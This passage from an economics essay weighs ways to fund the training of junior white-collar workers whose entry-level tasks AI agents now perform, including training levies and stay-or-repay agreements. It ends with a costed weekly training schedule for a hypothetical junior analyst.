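American taxpayers already subsidise medical residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The Brookings proposal rejects this for white-collar work. It would instead have firms that automate entry-level jobs pay into a shared training fund, and it hopes that charitable foundations would help with things like curricula. It may be hard to decide who owes money, though. A firm that dismisses 50 juniors is easy to identify, but a new firm that never hires any may be just as responsible for the shortage. (Another Brookings article, *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses*, suggests tax credits for retraining staff who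 have been laid off, but these wouldn't help people who have never had a job.)

The proposal is modelled on Britain's apprenticeship levy, which large employers can reclaim only by spending it on approved training. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter in the year after the levy began in 2017, although other rules changed at the same time. The levy is also a share of payroll, so a firm that replaces its juniors with AI pays less.

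Stay-or-repay agreements deal most directly with the problem of rivals hiring away trained novices. If a firm spends $60,000 training a novice and her debt falls steadily to zero over three years, a rival that wants to hire her after one year has to offer enough to cover the remaining $40,000. But the employer usually sets the price of the training, and a novice with a bullying manager may be unable to afford to leave. California has banned many such agreements signed since the start of 2026.

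### A week in a junior analyst's job

Suppose the marketing manager's company hires Omar as a junior analyst and wants him to be able to check forecasts one day. An hour of his ordinary work with AI agents is worth $100. He produces a quarter as much when he works unaided, and half as much when he attempts a forecast before looking at the agent's. The other training produces nothing the company can use.

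| Hours | Activity | Lost output | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Ordinary work with AI agents | $0 | – |
| 4 | A real analysis without AI | $300 | Proof course, error management training |
| 2 | Attempting forecasts before opening the agent's | $100 | Problem-solving before teaching (mixed results with AI) |
| 2 | Studying methods with a tutor that gives hints | $200 | Harvard physics course |
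| 2 | Briefings with simulated clients, with feedback | $200 | Novice counsellors |
| 1 | Looking for planted errors in notebooks | $100 | Visual search, pilots |
| 1 | Discussing the results with a senior analyst | $100 | Software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues |

The tutoring is scheduled at a fixed time each week because the students in Tennessee seldom sought help on their own. The hours for each method are guesses, since no experiment has tested this combination or shown how much of each method a novice needs.

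Omar's lost output comes to $1,000 a week, a quarter of what he would otherwise produce. The senior analyst also spends an hour with him and another preparing the errors, at $200 an hour. The total is $1,400 a week, or about $129,000 over two years of 46 working weeks each. In the earlier forecasting example, delegation cost $260 less per forecast when a specialist checked the agent's work than when a novice did. If the schedule turned Omar into a specialist, the company would recover the $129,000 after he had checked about 500 forecasts, if he stayed that long.

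If Omar is paid $1,800 a week, the company still comes out $800 ahead each week while it trains him. But if the agents improve until they can produce 80 percent of the value of his ordinary work without him, each hour he spends on that work adds only $20. The output lost to his 12 hours of training then falls to at most $240 a week, but his 28 hours of ordinary work add only $560, which is less than his salary. After his pay and the senior analyst's time, the company loses $1,640 a week, or about $75,000 a year.
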